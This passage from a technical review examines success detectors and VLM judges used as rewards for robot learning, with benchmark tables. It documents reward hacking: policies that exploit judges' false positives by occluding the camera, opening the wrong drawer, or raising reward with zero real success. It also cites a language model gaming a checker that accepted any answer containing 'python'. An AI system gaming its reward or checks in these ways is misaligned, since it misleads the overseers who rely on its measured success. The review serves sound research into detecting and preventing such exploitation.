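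RoboJev-27B, an openly available success detector released in October 2026, outputs only the probability that the robot did the task. Its input is ten frames from the main camera and, where available, the last frame from each of the other cameras. Chen (*RoboJev*, 2026) trained it on 52,598 episodes, more than half of them from Robometer's data. Another 10,216 came from public collections without reliable success labels. Chen included an episode from these collections only if GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol gave the same verdict, each with at least 90% confidence, and excluded any that Claude Opus 5.5 had judged differently.

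Chen also made failure examples by shortening successful videos and swapping instructions, much as Lee and colleagues did. These examples had a fixed weight of 0.5 in training. Chen warns that some labels may be wrong, because a shortened video can still satisfy a short instruction.

| | RoboReward 8B | Robometer-4B | RoboJev-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 45,072 scored episodes | Over a million trajectories | 52,598 episodes |
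| Output | Score from 1 to 5 at the end | Progress throughout and a success probability | Success probability at the end |
| Tested as a reward for training a policy | Yes | Yes | No |

Chen tested RoboJev and other models on two sets of held-out episodes. One used the SO-101, a robot arm that also appears in RoboJev's training data. The other used combinations of laboratory, robot and camera that were absent from RoboJev's robot training. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes a model accepts and the share of failures it rejects. Guessing therefore scores 50%.

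| Model | Input | SO-101 (268 episodes) | Unseen settings (459 episodes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev-27B | 10 frames and final views | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| The same model before robot training | 10 frames and final views | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 frames | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 frames | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 frames | 91.9% | 73.9% |
| Robometer-4B | Whole video | 67.7% | 59.8% |

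Robot training improved RoboJev on the familiar arm but not in unseen settings. The newer general-purpose VLMs came close to RoboJev with fewer images and no training for this purpose. The published RoboRewardBench ranking, from January 2026, puts RoboReward 8B first but predates all three of these models, so it doesn't show that RoboReward 8B would beat them, and Chen didn't test RoboReward 8B.

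Robometer's figures are low partly because Chen set the cut-off at a success probability of 0.5. In the unseen settings, Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 82% of the time, so it ranks rollouts better than its success-or-failure labels suggest. A different cut-off might help, and Wang and colleagues used 0.85.

A balanced accuracy of 78% can also be too low for a reward. If RoboJev accepted 78% of successes and 22% of failures, and the policy succeeded in 5% of its attempts, only about 16% of the accepted rollouts would be real successes. The actual share is probably higher, because RoboJev tends to underestimate the chance of success in unseen settings and so should produce fewer false positives and more false negatives.

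Sometimes a video doesn't show whether the robot succeeded. Chen had one person label 200 videos from public datasets, and that person couldn't judge 65 of them. RoboJev was right about 126 of the other 135, but that 93% accuracy doesn't cover the unclear ones.

Wang and colleagues tested Robometer as a reward for a VLA policy, OpenVLA-OFT, on the four main LIBERO suites. The policy practised inside a world model, a network that generates video of what the camera would show after each action. Before practice, the policy had been trained on one demonstration of each task and succeeded 43.4% of the time. The table shows its average success rate in LIBERO itself after practice in each of two versions of the world model. The second version had also been trained on the demonstrations.

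| Reward during practice | First world model | Second world model |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 50.6% | 53.2% |
| Untrained Qwen3-VL | 49.4% | 54.5% |
| Classifier trained on ten demonstrations per suite | 31.7% | 40.0% |

Robometer had no clear advantage over an untrained VLM, even though its training data included LIBERO. Part of the reason may be size, as Wang and colleagues used the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL. The small classifier made the policy worse than before practice because it was trained on clean demonstrations and misclassified the imperfect videos from the world model.

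### From benchmark accuracy to a training reward

The rollouts in RoboRewardBench come from demonstrations and from policies that other researchers were evaluating. None of these policies had been trained with one of the tested models as its reward. Wan and colleagues argue that average accuracy can be enough for choosing between recordings or policies, because nothing in those recordings was optimised against the score. Average accuracy is not enough for a training reward, because a rare scoring mistake can become common as the policy learns to repeat the behaviour that was wrongly rewarded.

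The simulated study partly answers this objection, because its policies trained with the learned rewards and the simulator measured their true success. More accurate reward models generally produced better policies. The real arm also succeeded more often after training with RoboReward. In these experiments, the policies improved despite the reward models' mistakes.

However, both experiments used DSRL, which leaves the pretrained policy's weights unchanged. The robot can only make movements that this policy already produces from some noise input, which limits how much training can exploit the reward model's mistakes. SimpleVLA-RL changes the policy's weights and removes the penalty for straying from a reference policy, so a policy trained that way is less constrained from exploiting those mistakes.

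In Wang and colleagues' results on LIBERO-Goal, the suite with new goals, the reward model that was more accurate on recorded rollouts didn't always produce the better policy. On about 10,000 recorded rollouts, Qwen3-VL had a precision of 61% and a recall of 25%, compared with 28% and 9% for Robometer. Yet in the first world model, training with Robometer produced the better policy, with 61.8% success against 56.8%. In the second, training with Qwen3-VL did, with 58.2% against 53.2%. Each success rate comes from 500 trials, so chance could account for part of a five-point gap. The recorded rollouts also came from LIBERO's simulator, whereas both models judged generated video during practice.

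A more direct test, which Wan and colleagues recommend, is to measure the reward model's errors on rollouts from both the first and the last version of the policy. Lee and colleagues could do this by having RoboReward score trials they have already run, the 20 attempts at the monkey task before practice and the 20 after it. The robot succeeded in 10 of the later attempts. If RoboReward gave a 5 to those 10 and few others, it would have stayed accurate. If it gave a 5 to 17 of the 20 later attempts, but had given a 5 to almost none of the failures before practice, the policy would have learned to produce failures that the model accepts.

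## Frozen VLM judges: a hacked reward and attempts to repair it

A frozen VLM judge is a general-purpose VLM that receives an instruction and images of a rollout, and answers whether the robot did the task. It is used without further training, so it needs no labelled failures and can be tried on any task someone can describe. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona et al., 2026) trained a simulated robot with such a judge as the only source of reward. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

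### The Assemble-Nut experiment

In Assemble-Nut, a task from the MetaWorld collection of simulated tabletop tasks, a robot arm has to pick up a ring-shaped nut and place it over a peg. The judge, Qwen3-VL, received frames from the attempt so far with the instruction "Pick up a nut and place it onto a peg" and output a 1 or a 0. In this experiment, it did so after every step, and its output was the reward for that step.

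Gumbsch and colleagues trained small networks rather than a VLA policy, using imitation bootstrapped reinforcement learning (IBRL). IBRL first trains one network on demonstrations and then a second by reinforcement learning. At each step both networks propose an action, and the robot carries out the one with the higher predicted value. The robot therefore started with some knowledge of how to do the task.

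Over five training runs, the judge's reward rose while the success rate measured by the simulator stayed at zero. The judge tended to accept attempts too early, for example when the gripper was still picking up the nut. On three successful demonstrations, it accepted 5.3% of the clips that ended before the task was complete, but only 0.6% of those that ended afterwards.

Gumbsch and colleagues attribute the failure to the false positives, which explain why the reward could rise without any success. A robot that stays in a pose the judge accepts can collect a reward of 1 at every step. But the missed successes probably mattered too. Even with no false positives, a judge that recognises only 0.6% of finished attempts gives the policy almost no reward for carrying the nut from the pick-up to the peg.

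Judging every step, as in HIL-SERL, gives each episode many chances for a false positive, which makes this kind of reward hacking easier. Gumbsch and colleagues chose this setup to show the effect clearly, and note that querying the judge so often would be impractical on a real robot. In their other experiments, the judge gives one verdict at the end of each episode.

### Demo2Reward: rewriting the judge's instruction

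Their remedy, Demo2Reward, leaves the VLM unchanged and searches for a better instruction before practice begins. It uses three demonstrations per task in simulation and ten on a real robot, with each step labeled for whether the task is complete. An 80-step demonstration gives 80 clips, which all start at the first step and each run one step longer than the one before.

A second VLM, the meta-critic, receives the current instruction, a labelled demonstration, the judge's error rates and five clips that it got wrong. The meta-critic writes a new instruction, and the judge uses it to classify all the clips again. The program keeps the new instruction if it raises the score

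$$\text{TNR} + 0.01 \times \text{TPR}$$

where TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of unfinished clips that the judge rejects, and TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of finished clips that it accepts. The search runs for 100 rounds.

With these weights, cutting the false-positive rate by one percentage point raises the score as much as going from recognising no successes to recognising all of them. For a task in which the robot moves a can into a container, the original instruction scores 0.739 + 0.010 = 0.749 and the final one scores 1.000 + 0.007 = 1.007. An instruction that makes the judge reject everything scores 1.000, far above the original, but is useless as a reward. Searches that reach such an instruction rarely recover, so Gumbsch and colleagues run ten searches per task and keep the best result.

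The table shows how often the judge accepted finished and unfinished clips with the original instruction and with the final one.

| Task | Finished, original | Unfinished, original | Finished, final | Unfinished, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a can into its container | 100% | 26.1% | 68.8% | 0% |
| Place a nut on a peg (Assemble-Nut) | 0.6% | 5.3% | 14.9% | 0% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% | 0% | 41.3% | 0% |
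| Fit a square nut onto a square peg | 33.3% | 1.4% | 6.7% | 0% |

For the square nut, the final instruction cut the judge's false positive rate from 1.4% to zero, but the judge then recognised only one finished clip in 15 instead of one in three. The policy trained with the final instruction still did better. Apparently, a reward can miss most successes and still be useful if it is given only for real ones. The demonstrations, which also enter training with correct labels, probably helped make up for the missed successes.

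The zeros in the last column are limited evidence, because the program chose the instruction using the same clips. Every unfinished clip also comes from a demonstration that later succeeded, and none shows a nut lying beside the peg. The classifier in USER seems to have the same gap.

Some of the final instructions contain conditions that a person would be unlikely to write. For pushing a mug under a coffee machine, the judge must check for a small green dot near the spout. One alternative instruction for putting the cover on a box requires the box to be visibly lifted off the table. Another final instruction describes a blue stick as red. Gumbsch and colleagues suggest that such wording fits the way the VLM represents the scene. But it may just fit three demonstrations, and a designer can't tell from it which failures the judge will accept.

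### What the new instructions achieved

The best evidence for Demo2Reward is therefore the success of the trained policies, which the simulator measured separately. On four MetaWorld tasks, policies trained with the simulator's own success label peaked at success rates of about 60 to 80%. Policies trained with the judge's original instruction scored far lower. Demo2Reward raised success rates by up to 40%, and on the mug task its policies did nearly as well as those trained with the simulator's label. Different searches produced quite different instructions, but on the two tasks where Gumbsch and colleagues compared them, the policies ended at similar success rates.

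RoboReward, the reward model trained on robot videos, did not produce a useful policy on these tasks. Gumbsch and colleagues tried its original five-point scores, the same scores rescaled to between 0 and 1, and a binary version, but none led to consistent success. They suspect that a model trained on real robots transfers poorly to simulated images.

In a test on a real robot, the arm started with a lid in its gripper and had to put it on a pot. After around 100 episodes, the success rate with Demo2Reward was 20% higher than with the original instruction and about the same as with a hand-written rule. That rule also measured success in the test, and it checks only whether the gripper is within a few centimetres of a target position. The final instruction, however, requires the lid to rest on the pot without the gripper holding it. The experiment shows that the robot learned to reach the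 right place, but not that it reliably closed the pot.

Gumbsch and colleagues also tried to improve the plain judge. A 32-billion-parameter version was no better than the 8-billion one on two tasks, and sometimes worse. Showing the judge the full video, asking it to explain its verdict, and adding a demonstration video for comparison each led to worse policies than showing it five frames and asking for a single character. They acknowledge that an instruction fitted to a few demonstrations may stop working if the camera or lighting changes.

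### VLMeg: a picture of success for comparison

Liu and colleagues keep the wording fixed by hand and change the images instead. Their method, VLMeg, uses GPT-5.5 as the judge and trains small policies from scratch rather than fine-tuning a VLA policy.

They first tested the judge on 20 images of a simulated faucet. The robot had turned the handle in ten of the images, and in the other ten the arm was in almost the same pose but the handle hadn't moved. Given only the task description and one image, the judge was right 42% of the time, worse than guessing. (One pass over 20 images cannot give exactly 42%, so the figure is presumably an average over several passes.) When the judge also received an image of the starting state and one of the completed task, its accuracy rose to 100%.

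The result was very different when the arm was far from the expert's pose, even though nothing blocked the view of the faucet. On ten successes and ten failures of this kind, the judge accepted 20% of each, so its verdicts contained no information about whether the handle had turned. The prompts for most VLMeg tasks tell the VLM to ignore the position of the arm, but the faucet prompts do not. Adding that instruction might have improved the result.

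VLMeg avoids the problem by asking for a verdict only when the robot looks much like the expert:

1. Before practice, Liu and colleagues fine-tune a video generator on three to five expert videos. At the start of each episode, it takes the first camera image and generates a video of the robot completing the task from there.
2. During the episode, a small network compares each camera image with the last part of the generated video.
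3. If no image reaches a similarity of 0.95, the episode counts as a failure and the program doesn't query the VLM.
4. Otherwise, the program picks the most similar image from the whole episode. The VLM compares it with the first camera image and the last frame of the generated video, and answers 1 or 0.
5. The program adds ten times this answer to the reward for every step.

The policy also receives a reward for similarity to the generated video, because early in training it would hardly ever reach step 4 by chance. This reward cannot replace the verdict, since a robot can copy the expert's arm movements beside the faucet without touching it. Policies trained on similarity alone did worse. When Liu and colleagues multiplied the verdict by one instead of ten, the similarity reward dominated and the policy performed poorly at opening a faucet.

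Choosing the best image makes the question easier, but it also changes what counts as success. If the robot stacks a cube and then knocks it off, the program can still pick an image of the cube in place and count the episode as a success, as the "success_once" rule in RLinf-VLA would. A robot that completes the task in an unusual way may earn no reward, because its images never look enough like the expert's. The push that SimpleVLA-RL's policy discovered could go unrewarded for this reason, even if it left the can in the right place.

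The program also picks the image in which a failed attempt looks most like a success, so near misses are the failures that matter most. Liu and colleagues' test contained only ten failures with the arm in an expert-like pose, and in all of them the handle was untouched. The VLM made no errors on these ten, but that result is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 26%, and a half-turned handle would be a harder test. The prompts for two other tasks do mention near misses, and one tells the VLM that a partly open door does not count.

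### How well VLMeg trained policies

VLMeg outperformed RoboReward, Robometer, VLAC and Robo-Dopamine on 12 MetaWorld tasks, although several of them did fairly well on easy tasks such as closing a door. Most policies trained for 300,000 steps. Training took 6.6 hours with VLMeg and 5.2 with RoboReward, so generating videos did not slow training much.

Liu and colleagues replaced the human success signal in HIL-SERL with VLMeg to train a real arm to close a drawer, move an apple onto a plate and stack cubes. Operators still corrected the robot, but less often as the success rate rose. With RoboReward, they had to keep intervening because its scores did not separate near misses from successes. Simulated images might explain RoboReward's poor results in MetaWorld, but this experiment used none.

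The choice of VLM mattered much more than in the Demo2Reward experiments. GPT-5.5 and GPT-4.1 gave much better policies than Cosmos-Reason2-8B, a small open model. The choice of VLM may also explain why an example of success helped in one project and hurt in the other. Liu and colleagues gave a large model three still images, while Gumbsch and colleagues gave a small one a ten-frame demonstration and a five-frame attempt.

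### Yes-or-no verdicts against progress scores

Liu and colleagues argue that VLMs are better suited to answering a yes-or-no question than to predicting an exact reward, because answering questions about images is close to what they were trained to do. Lee and colleagues instead chose a progress score for RoboReward. In their simulated study, policies trained with a progress score did better than those trained with a success label from a VLM.

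The two setups differ in almost every respect:

| | RoboReward's simulated study | VLMeg |
|---|---|---|
| VLM | Trained to output the score or the label | Frozen |
| Input | Video of the episode | One selected image and two for comparison |
| Policy | Trained beforehand, then adjusted with DSRL | Trained from scratch |
| Other rewards | None | Similarity to a generated video |

VLMeg's advantage over the progress models is weak evidence for the yes-or-no format, since its policies also received a dense reward. Without that reward, the judge's verdicts were too rare for efficient learning. Most of the competing models also had no access to the expert videos. The exception, a version of Robo-Dopamine fine-tuned on them, sometimes did worse than the original model.

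The findings conflict less than the claims do. The success label in Lee and colleagues' study did worse because of the VLM's errors, not because the label was a single bit. VLMeg reduces such errors by leaving out images on which the judge is unreliable, and gets information about partial progress from another source. Liu and colleagues accept that progress models can work well for fine-tuning policies that already have some skill, including VLA policies.

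### A judge for generated video

Wang and colleagues did use the judge to fine-tune a VLA policy, OpenVLA-OFT, inside a world model. The policy outputs eight movements, the world model generates the next eight frames, and the policy responds to those. At the end, Qwen3-VL judges the generated video, and its verdict is the reward in GRPO. The prompt contains little more than LIBERO's description of the task. Longer prompts with detailed criteria made the judge too strict and lowered its recall.

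On real LIBERO rollouts, about 10,000 per suite, both Qwen3-VL and Robometer were far more accurate on Object, the suite with new objects, than on Goal:

| Suite | Qwen3-VL precision | Qwen3-VL recall | Robometer precision | Robometer recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 90.6% | 91.8% | 94.3% | 94.8% |
| Goal | 61.1% | 24.5% | 27.5% | 8.9% |

Qwen3-VL also did well on the other two suites, where Robometer's accuracy unexpectedly fell. The poor result on Goal may be partly due to different interpretations of the instructions. LIBERO counts a task as complete when the bowl touches the plate, even if the gripper still holds it, and a VLM could reasonably label that unfinished.

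Wang and colleagues put precision first, as Gumbsch and colleagues do. Precision matters in GRPO because each attempt is scored against the others in its group. In a group of failures, a single false positive gets the only positive advantage, so the policy learns to repeat it. If the judge instead misses the only success in a group, the program drops the group and wastes only some computing time. Missed successes do more harm later in training, when the eight attempts in a group may all succeed. If the judge misses one, that attempt gets the only negative advantage, and the policy learns to avoid a movement that worked.

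To reduce false positives, the program asks the VLM for five answers per video and accepts the rollout only if at least four say success. If each answer says success with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance of acceptance is

$$5q^4(1-q) + q^5$$

With voting, an uncertain judge ($q = 0.5$) would accept the failed video about 19% of the time instead of half the time, but a confidently wrong judge ($q = 0.9$) would still accept it 92% of the time.

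### A success that physics would not give

When the judge scores video generated by a world model, the reward can be wrong even if the judge describes the video perfectly. The world model might show a bowl sticking to the gripper when the real gripper would have missed it. It can also redraw an object in its first-frame position after the robot has moved it. Wang and colleagues call this "first-frame ghosting" and reduce it by adding more noise to the first frame as the video gets longer.

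Let $h$ be the chance that the world model shows a success for movements that would really fail, $r$ the judge's recall and $f$ its false positive rate, both measured on the generated video. The chance that a real failure earns a reward is then

$$h\,r + (1-h)\,f$$

With $h = 0.10$, $r = 0.90$ and $f = 0.02$, this is 0.108. A perfect judge would lower it only to 0.10, because nearly all the error comes from the world model.

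Wang and colleagues address this error by generating each accepted video a second time, with the same movements but different random noise. If the judge rejects the second video, the rollout is dropped from the update. In the example, if the two videos' errors were independent, only about 1.2% of real failures would pass both tests. The method can't catch an error that appears in both videos, as would happen if the world model showed the bowl sticking to the gripper every time.

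This check, which the paper calls dual-noise verification, raised the average success rate by 2.9 points with a world model trained without any data from the four suites, and by 2.6 points with one that was also trained on ten demonstrations per suite. It helped most on LIBERO-Long, where small errors in the video have more time to build up.

The next table compares these results with practice in LIBERO itself, where the simulator supplies the success label. All the policies started from one demonstration per task. The data column gives the number of recordings from the suite being tested.

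| Practice | Recordings per suite | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 54.6% | 46.4% | 52.2% | 20.2% | 43.4% |
| In LIBERO, short | 522 | 58.4% | 60.2% | 55.2% | 17.6% | 47.9% |
| In LIBERO, long | 2,570 | 68.8% | 78.8% | 65.2% | 22.4% | 58.8% |
| World model, no data from the suite | 10 | 65.8% | 47.2% | 60.2% | 35.8% | 52.3% |
| World model, 10 demonstrations | 10 | 73.2% | 60.2% | 58.4% | 36.6% | 57.1% |
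| World model, 500 rollouts | 510 | 82.0% | 79.8% | 63.4% | 38.6% | 66.0% |

The comparison with LIBERO practice is about data, not reward quality. The short run had one update and the long run had ten, while the policies in the world model received 20 or 50 updates.

The Object and Goal suites help separate the judge's errors from the world model's. On Object, the judge was accurate on real rollouts, but the first world model rendered the unfamiliar objects badly, and practice raised success by only 0.8 points. Training the world model on 500 rollouts raised the gain to 33.4 points with the same judge. On Goal, the judge was poor, and the same improvement to the world model raised the gain only from 8.0 to 11.2 points.

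The Object suite may also show over-optimization. When the policy was trained in the first world model without the second video, its success rate in LIBERO rose from 46.4% to 53.2% after ten updates, then fell to 46.0% after 20. Wang and colleagues stopped training on this suite at 20 updates because the judge tended to accept every rollout in a group beyond that point. If the same happened in the first world model, the judge was accepting nearly everything from a policy that failed more than half the time in LIBERO. They don't report the share of accepted rollouts, so this is unconfirmed. Each success rate also comes from only 500 trials.

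A test on a real arm gives some independent evidence that the policies learned more than how to get high scores from the judge. Wang and colleagues trained a world model on public robot data and four hours of free play, in which an operator moved objects around with no set task. The policy learned from three demonstrations of each new task and then practised only in generated video. Over four tasks, such as putting a spoon in a bowl, successes rose from 60 to 86 in 120 real trials.

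Designers can also adapt the judge to the robot instead of keeping it frozen. *VLAW* (2026) fine-tunes Qwen3-VL on real rollouts before using it to score generated ones for π0.5, and trains the world model on both successful and failed rollouts of the policy. The paper reports an 11.6% improvement over its baseline on contact-rich tasks. This approach needs labelled rollouts from the target tasks, a requirement Wang and colleagues set out to avoid.

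### VLA-RFT: similarity instead of a verdict

A world model can also supply a reward without any judgment of success. Li, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *VLA-RFT*, start from a frame in an expert recording and let the policy propose several versions of the next movements. The world model generates a short video for each version, and the reward is higher the more closely the video matches what the expert's movements lead to:

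$$R = -\sum_{t}\big[\lambda_1\, L_1(\hat o_t, o_t) + \lambda_2\, \text{LPIPS}(\hat o_t, o_t)\big]$$

Here $\hat o_t$ is a frame from the policy's video and $o_t$ is the matching expert frame. $L_1$ measures the difference between pixels, and LPIPS uses a trained network to measure how different two images look. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance the two. As in GRPO, the update favours versions with a higher reward than the group's average.

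If the expert's frames come from the original recording, the policy also loses reward for flaws in the world model. When the model renders the bowl slightly blurred, even a perfect copy of the expert's movements will not match the recording. The best version of the reward therefore runs the expert's movements through the world model too. Both videos then contain similar flaws, and identical movements get the highest possible reward.

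This is close to imitation learning, except that it measures a mistake by its visible effects. A small error as the gripper closes on a bowl can leave the bowl on the table in the generated video while the expert lifts it, so it is penalized far more than the same error in free space. The results suggest this difference matters. After 400 updates, average success on LIBERO had risen from 86.6% to 91.1%, whereas a reward that compared only the movements raised it by 1.1 points. With the objects, the target and the robot's starting position all shifted slightly, success rose from 63.5% to 70.0%, but under larger shifts it rose only from 34.0% to 37.0%.

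No VLM judges success here, so none can wrongly accept a failure. But the formula also gives no special weight to the difference between success and failure. A bowl that lands just beyond the plate's rim changes few pixels, so it may lose less reward than a bowl that reaches the plate by a different route. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the expert recordings limit what the policy can learn, and suggest a learned reward model such as VLAC as a replacement. That would let the policy improve on the expert but also bring back the risk of false positives.

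## What the cases share and how each signal can be exploited

Every method described so far turns a judgment of success into a number and trains a policy to raise that number. The methods differ in who sets the criterion, what information the detector uses, and how strongly training pushes the policy to exploit the detector's mistakes.

| Case | Who sets the criterion | What the detector sees | When it gives a verdict | How strongly training optimises against it | Exploitation observed |
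|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleVLA-RL | The benchmark's programmer | Exact simulator state | During the episode, up to the first success | Strongly: many policy-gradient updates, no penalty for leaving the reference policy | Pushing instead of grasping, which may be a good solution |
| HIL-SERL, ConRFT | The operator who labels images | Camera images | At every step | Strongly: Q-learning, with a person stepping in | None reported |
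| Steps-to-go model | Whoever recorded and trimmed the demonstrations | Camera images | At every step | Fairly strongly: policy gradient over hours of practice | Success sometimes peaked and then fell, for unclear reasons |
| Recap | Human raters | The robot's attempt | After the rollout | Weakly: one or two rounds of tagged imitation | None reported, and no test for it |
| RoboReward | The scoring rubric, and the people and models that applied it to the training videos | Video of the rollout | After the rollout | Moderately in its own robot test, which left the policy's weights fixed | Opening the wrong drawer, in a later simulated test |
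| Frozen VLM judge | Whoever writes the instruction | Video frames | At every step or at the end | Strongly in Assemble-Nut | Reward rose while success stayed at zero |

A policy trained with weak optimisation may not exploit even a serious flaw in its success detector, so the lack of reported exploitation in Recap is weak evidence that its labels are good.

### Why an accurate detector can fail as a reward

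Suppose a robot has to put a bowl on a plate, and a detector judges the final camera image. The robot succeeds in 80% of its attempts. The detector accepts 90% of these successes and rejects all ordinary failures, so an attempt earns 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 on average. The robot can also hide the bowl by holding its gripper in front of the camera. The detector accepts this pose 85% of the time, and the pose takes no skill, so it earns 0.85 on average.

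The designers test the detector on 1,000 rollouts from the starting policy, and one of them happens to show the pose.

| | Starting policy | Policy that always poses |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Real success rate | 80% | 0% |
| Detector's accuracy | 92% | 15% |
| Accepted rollouts that are real successes | 99.9% | 0% |

The detector is the same in both columns. Its test accuracy is averaged over rollouts from the starting policy, but training changes the policy so that it produces different rollouts that earn more reward.

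*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a precedent for this pose from a 2017 experiment, in which a person watched a robot hand on a screen from a single angle and judged whether it was holding an object. The policy learned to put the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to grasp it.

Training may never reach the second column. With 512 rollouts per update, as in SRPO, the pose would appear about once every two updates. Meanwhile, the robot also gets better at placing the bowl, and once it succeeds in more than about 94% of attempts, placing earns more reward than posing. The outcome depends on whether the robot reaches that success rate before it learns to pose.

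Research on language models supports this. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of wrong verdicts in reinforcement learning. In one set of controlled arithmetic tasks, the damage from a false positive depended on the extra reward its trigger earned multiplied by how often the trigger occurred at the start. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. By the same logic, a pose that the detector accepted half the time would be harmless here, because 0.5 is less than 0.72.

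Some exploits are common from the start. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026; not the HIL-SERL team) used PPO with different rewards to fine-tune a diffusion policy on a single simulated task. An arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet while the upper drawer is already slightly open. The table shows the starting rates and the changes in percentage points.

| | Opened the middle drawer | Failed, but opened the upper drawer further |
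|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Reward from Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Reward from RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Reward from the simulator's drawer measurement | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Robometer scored a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, yet it would have passed the two usual checks. The success rate rose during training, and before training Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. The 85% figure was high because most failures were attempts in which little happened, and these are easy to recognise.

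The wrong drawer didn't even have to score higher than the right one. Suppose training maximises the reward minus $\lambda$ times the policy's distance from the starting policy $\pi_0$ (measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). The best policy then produces a rollout $\tau$ with probability

$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\lambda}$$

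When $\lambda$ is large, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average of the rollouts it competes with. Robometer's average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all rollouts. Successes and wrong-drawer failures were both well above the overall average, so both became more common, while attempts that had achieved little became less common.

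Luo and colleagues then applied this rule to a second task before training on it. In this task, the arm stacks a red cube on a block with a decoy cube nearby. The rule predicted trouble in one of three arrangements. Training with Robometer raised the share of rollouts that stacked the decoy from 20% to 69% in that arrangement, while the share fell to zero in the other two.

### What makes a reward hackable

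Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, describe reward hacking as optimising an imperfect proxy reward $\tilde R$ in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward $R$. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. With $J$ for expected return, this means that for every pair of policies

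$$J_{\tilde R}(\pi') > J_{\tilde R}(\pi) \;\Rightarrow\; J_R(\pi') \ge J_R(\pi)$$

The detector in the bowl example fails this test because switching from placing to posing raises the proxy return from 0.72 to 0.85 and lowers the true return from 0.8 to 0.

A detector can make many errors and still give a higher average reward to a policy that succeeds more often. If it accepts 90% of successes and 5% of failures, regardless of what they look like, a policy with success rate $p$ earns $0.05 + 0.85p$ on average. With the starting policy, this detector would be 91% accurate, slightly less accurate than the detector that the pose fools.

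Real detectors' errors usually depend on what the rollout looks like, and the theory for such detectors is discouraging. Skalse and colleagues show that if training can reach every stochastic policy, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, like the detector with random errors, or if one of the two rewards is constant. This is because expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. If two non-constant rewards rank policies differently, some change in behaviour raises one expected return and lowers the other.

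This proves that a harmful change exists, but it doesn't show that training will produce it. The result is less strict when training is limited to a finite set of policies, because unhackable pairs always exist in that case. This gives designers a reason to restrict the policies that training can reach.

Later definitions add a threshold for harm. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a policy as reward hacking if it earns less true reward than a base policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) applies the idea to a single update, which induces reward hacking if it raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

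Under either definition, the drawer result counts as reward hacking only if opening the wrong drawer is harmful enough. If a success adds 1 to the true return and opening a wrong drawer subtracts $c$, training with Robometer changed the average true return by $0.102 - 0.109c$. This is negative when $c$ is above about 0.94, which is plausible for a medicine cabinet and unlikely for a chest of clothes. Measuring only the success rate would show an improvement in both cases.

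### Availability, credibility and breadth

In their survey, Wan and colleagues compare ways of scoring robot behaviour by availability and credibility. Availability is higher when verdicts take fewer resources to produce, come earlier in a rollout and can be requested more often. Credibility is how much we can infer about task success from a high score. They argue that credibility falls as availability rises.

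Recap's raters and the frozen VLM judge fit this pattern. A rater must watch a whole rollout to produce one label, but can notice a spill or a badly folded sleeve. A VLM judge needs only an instruction and can give a verdict at every step, but its verdicts in Assemble-Nut were almost useless.

Two other cases fit this trade-off less well. A simulator's predicate takes almost no compute and exactly tests the condition the programmer wrote. HIL-SERL's classifier takes five minutes of human input and then scores every step. The computer booted after the robot assembled its motherboard, which suggests that the classifier is fairly credible. But the predicate tests only one goal in one simulator, and the classifier covers only one task in one workspace. The trade-off is more convincing with breadth as a third property, because a designer who wants a detector that works on any task with little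 compute or human effort has to accept less credible results.

Human judgment is not always credible either, as the example of the hand in front of the camera shows. Wan and colleagues base the trade-off on a qualitative comparison of detector families, so it is better understood as a tendency than a measured law.

They also distinguish four uses of a detector, which place different demands on it:

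| Use | What it requires | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data | Good average accuracy, with false positives counted separately | The policy imitates a failure |
| Ranking policies | Good average accuracy and calibration | The wrong policy goes into service |
| Training reward | No flaw that optimisation can reach | The policy satisfies the detector without doing the task |
| Allowing or blocking actions as the robot runs | No flaw that optimisation can reach, and an answer within milliseconds | Damaged hardware |

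Recap falls between the first and third uses. In the first round, raters judge rollouts from a policy that has never been trained on their verdicts, so it cannot have learned to exploit their mistakes. In later rounds, the rollouts come from a policy trained on earlier verdicts, so the raters need to be more accurate each time.

Even when a success detector is used only to choose data, its false positives can be hard to find afterwards. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) tried to pick out the failures among simulated episodes that the robot's own check had accepted. In the robot's joint readings, the failures differed from the successes only in velocity, by about one part in a thousand. A noiseless simulator can resolve that difference, but real sensors could not.

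### Testing a detector that a policy optimises against

Of the nine metrics that Wan and colleagues propose, six are for detectors that select data or policies. They include the number of independent rollouts, the agreement between annotators, and the increase in error on an unfamiliar robot. The other three are for detectors that a policy optimises against. One compares the detector's errors before and after training, and another counts the false positives that a deliberate search can find. The third asks how much of the gain in reward other judges confirm:

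$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{panel}}}{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}$$

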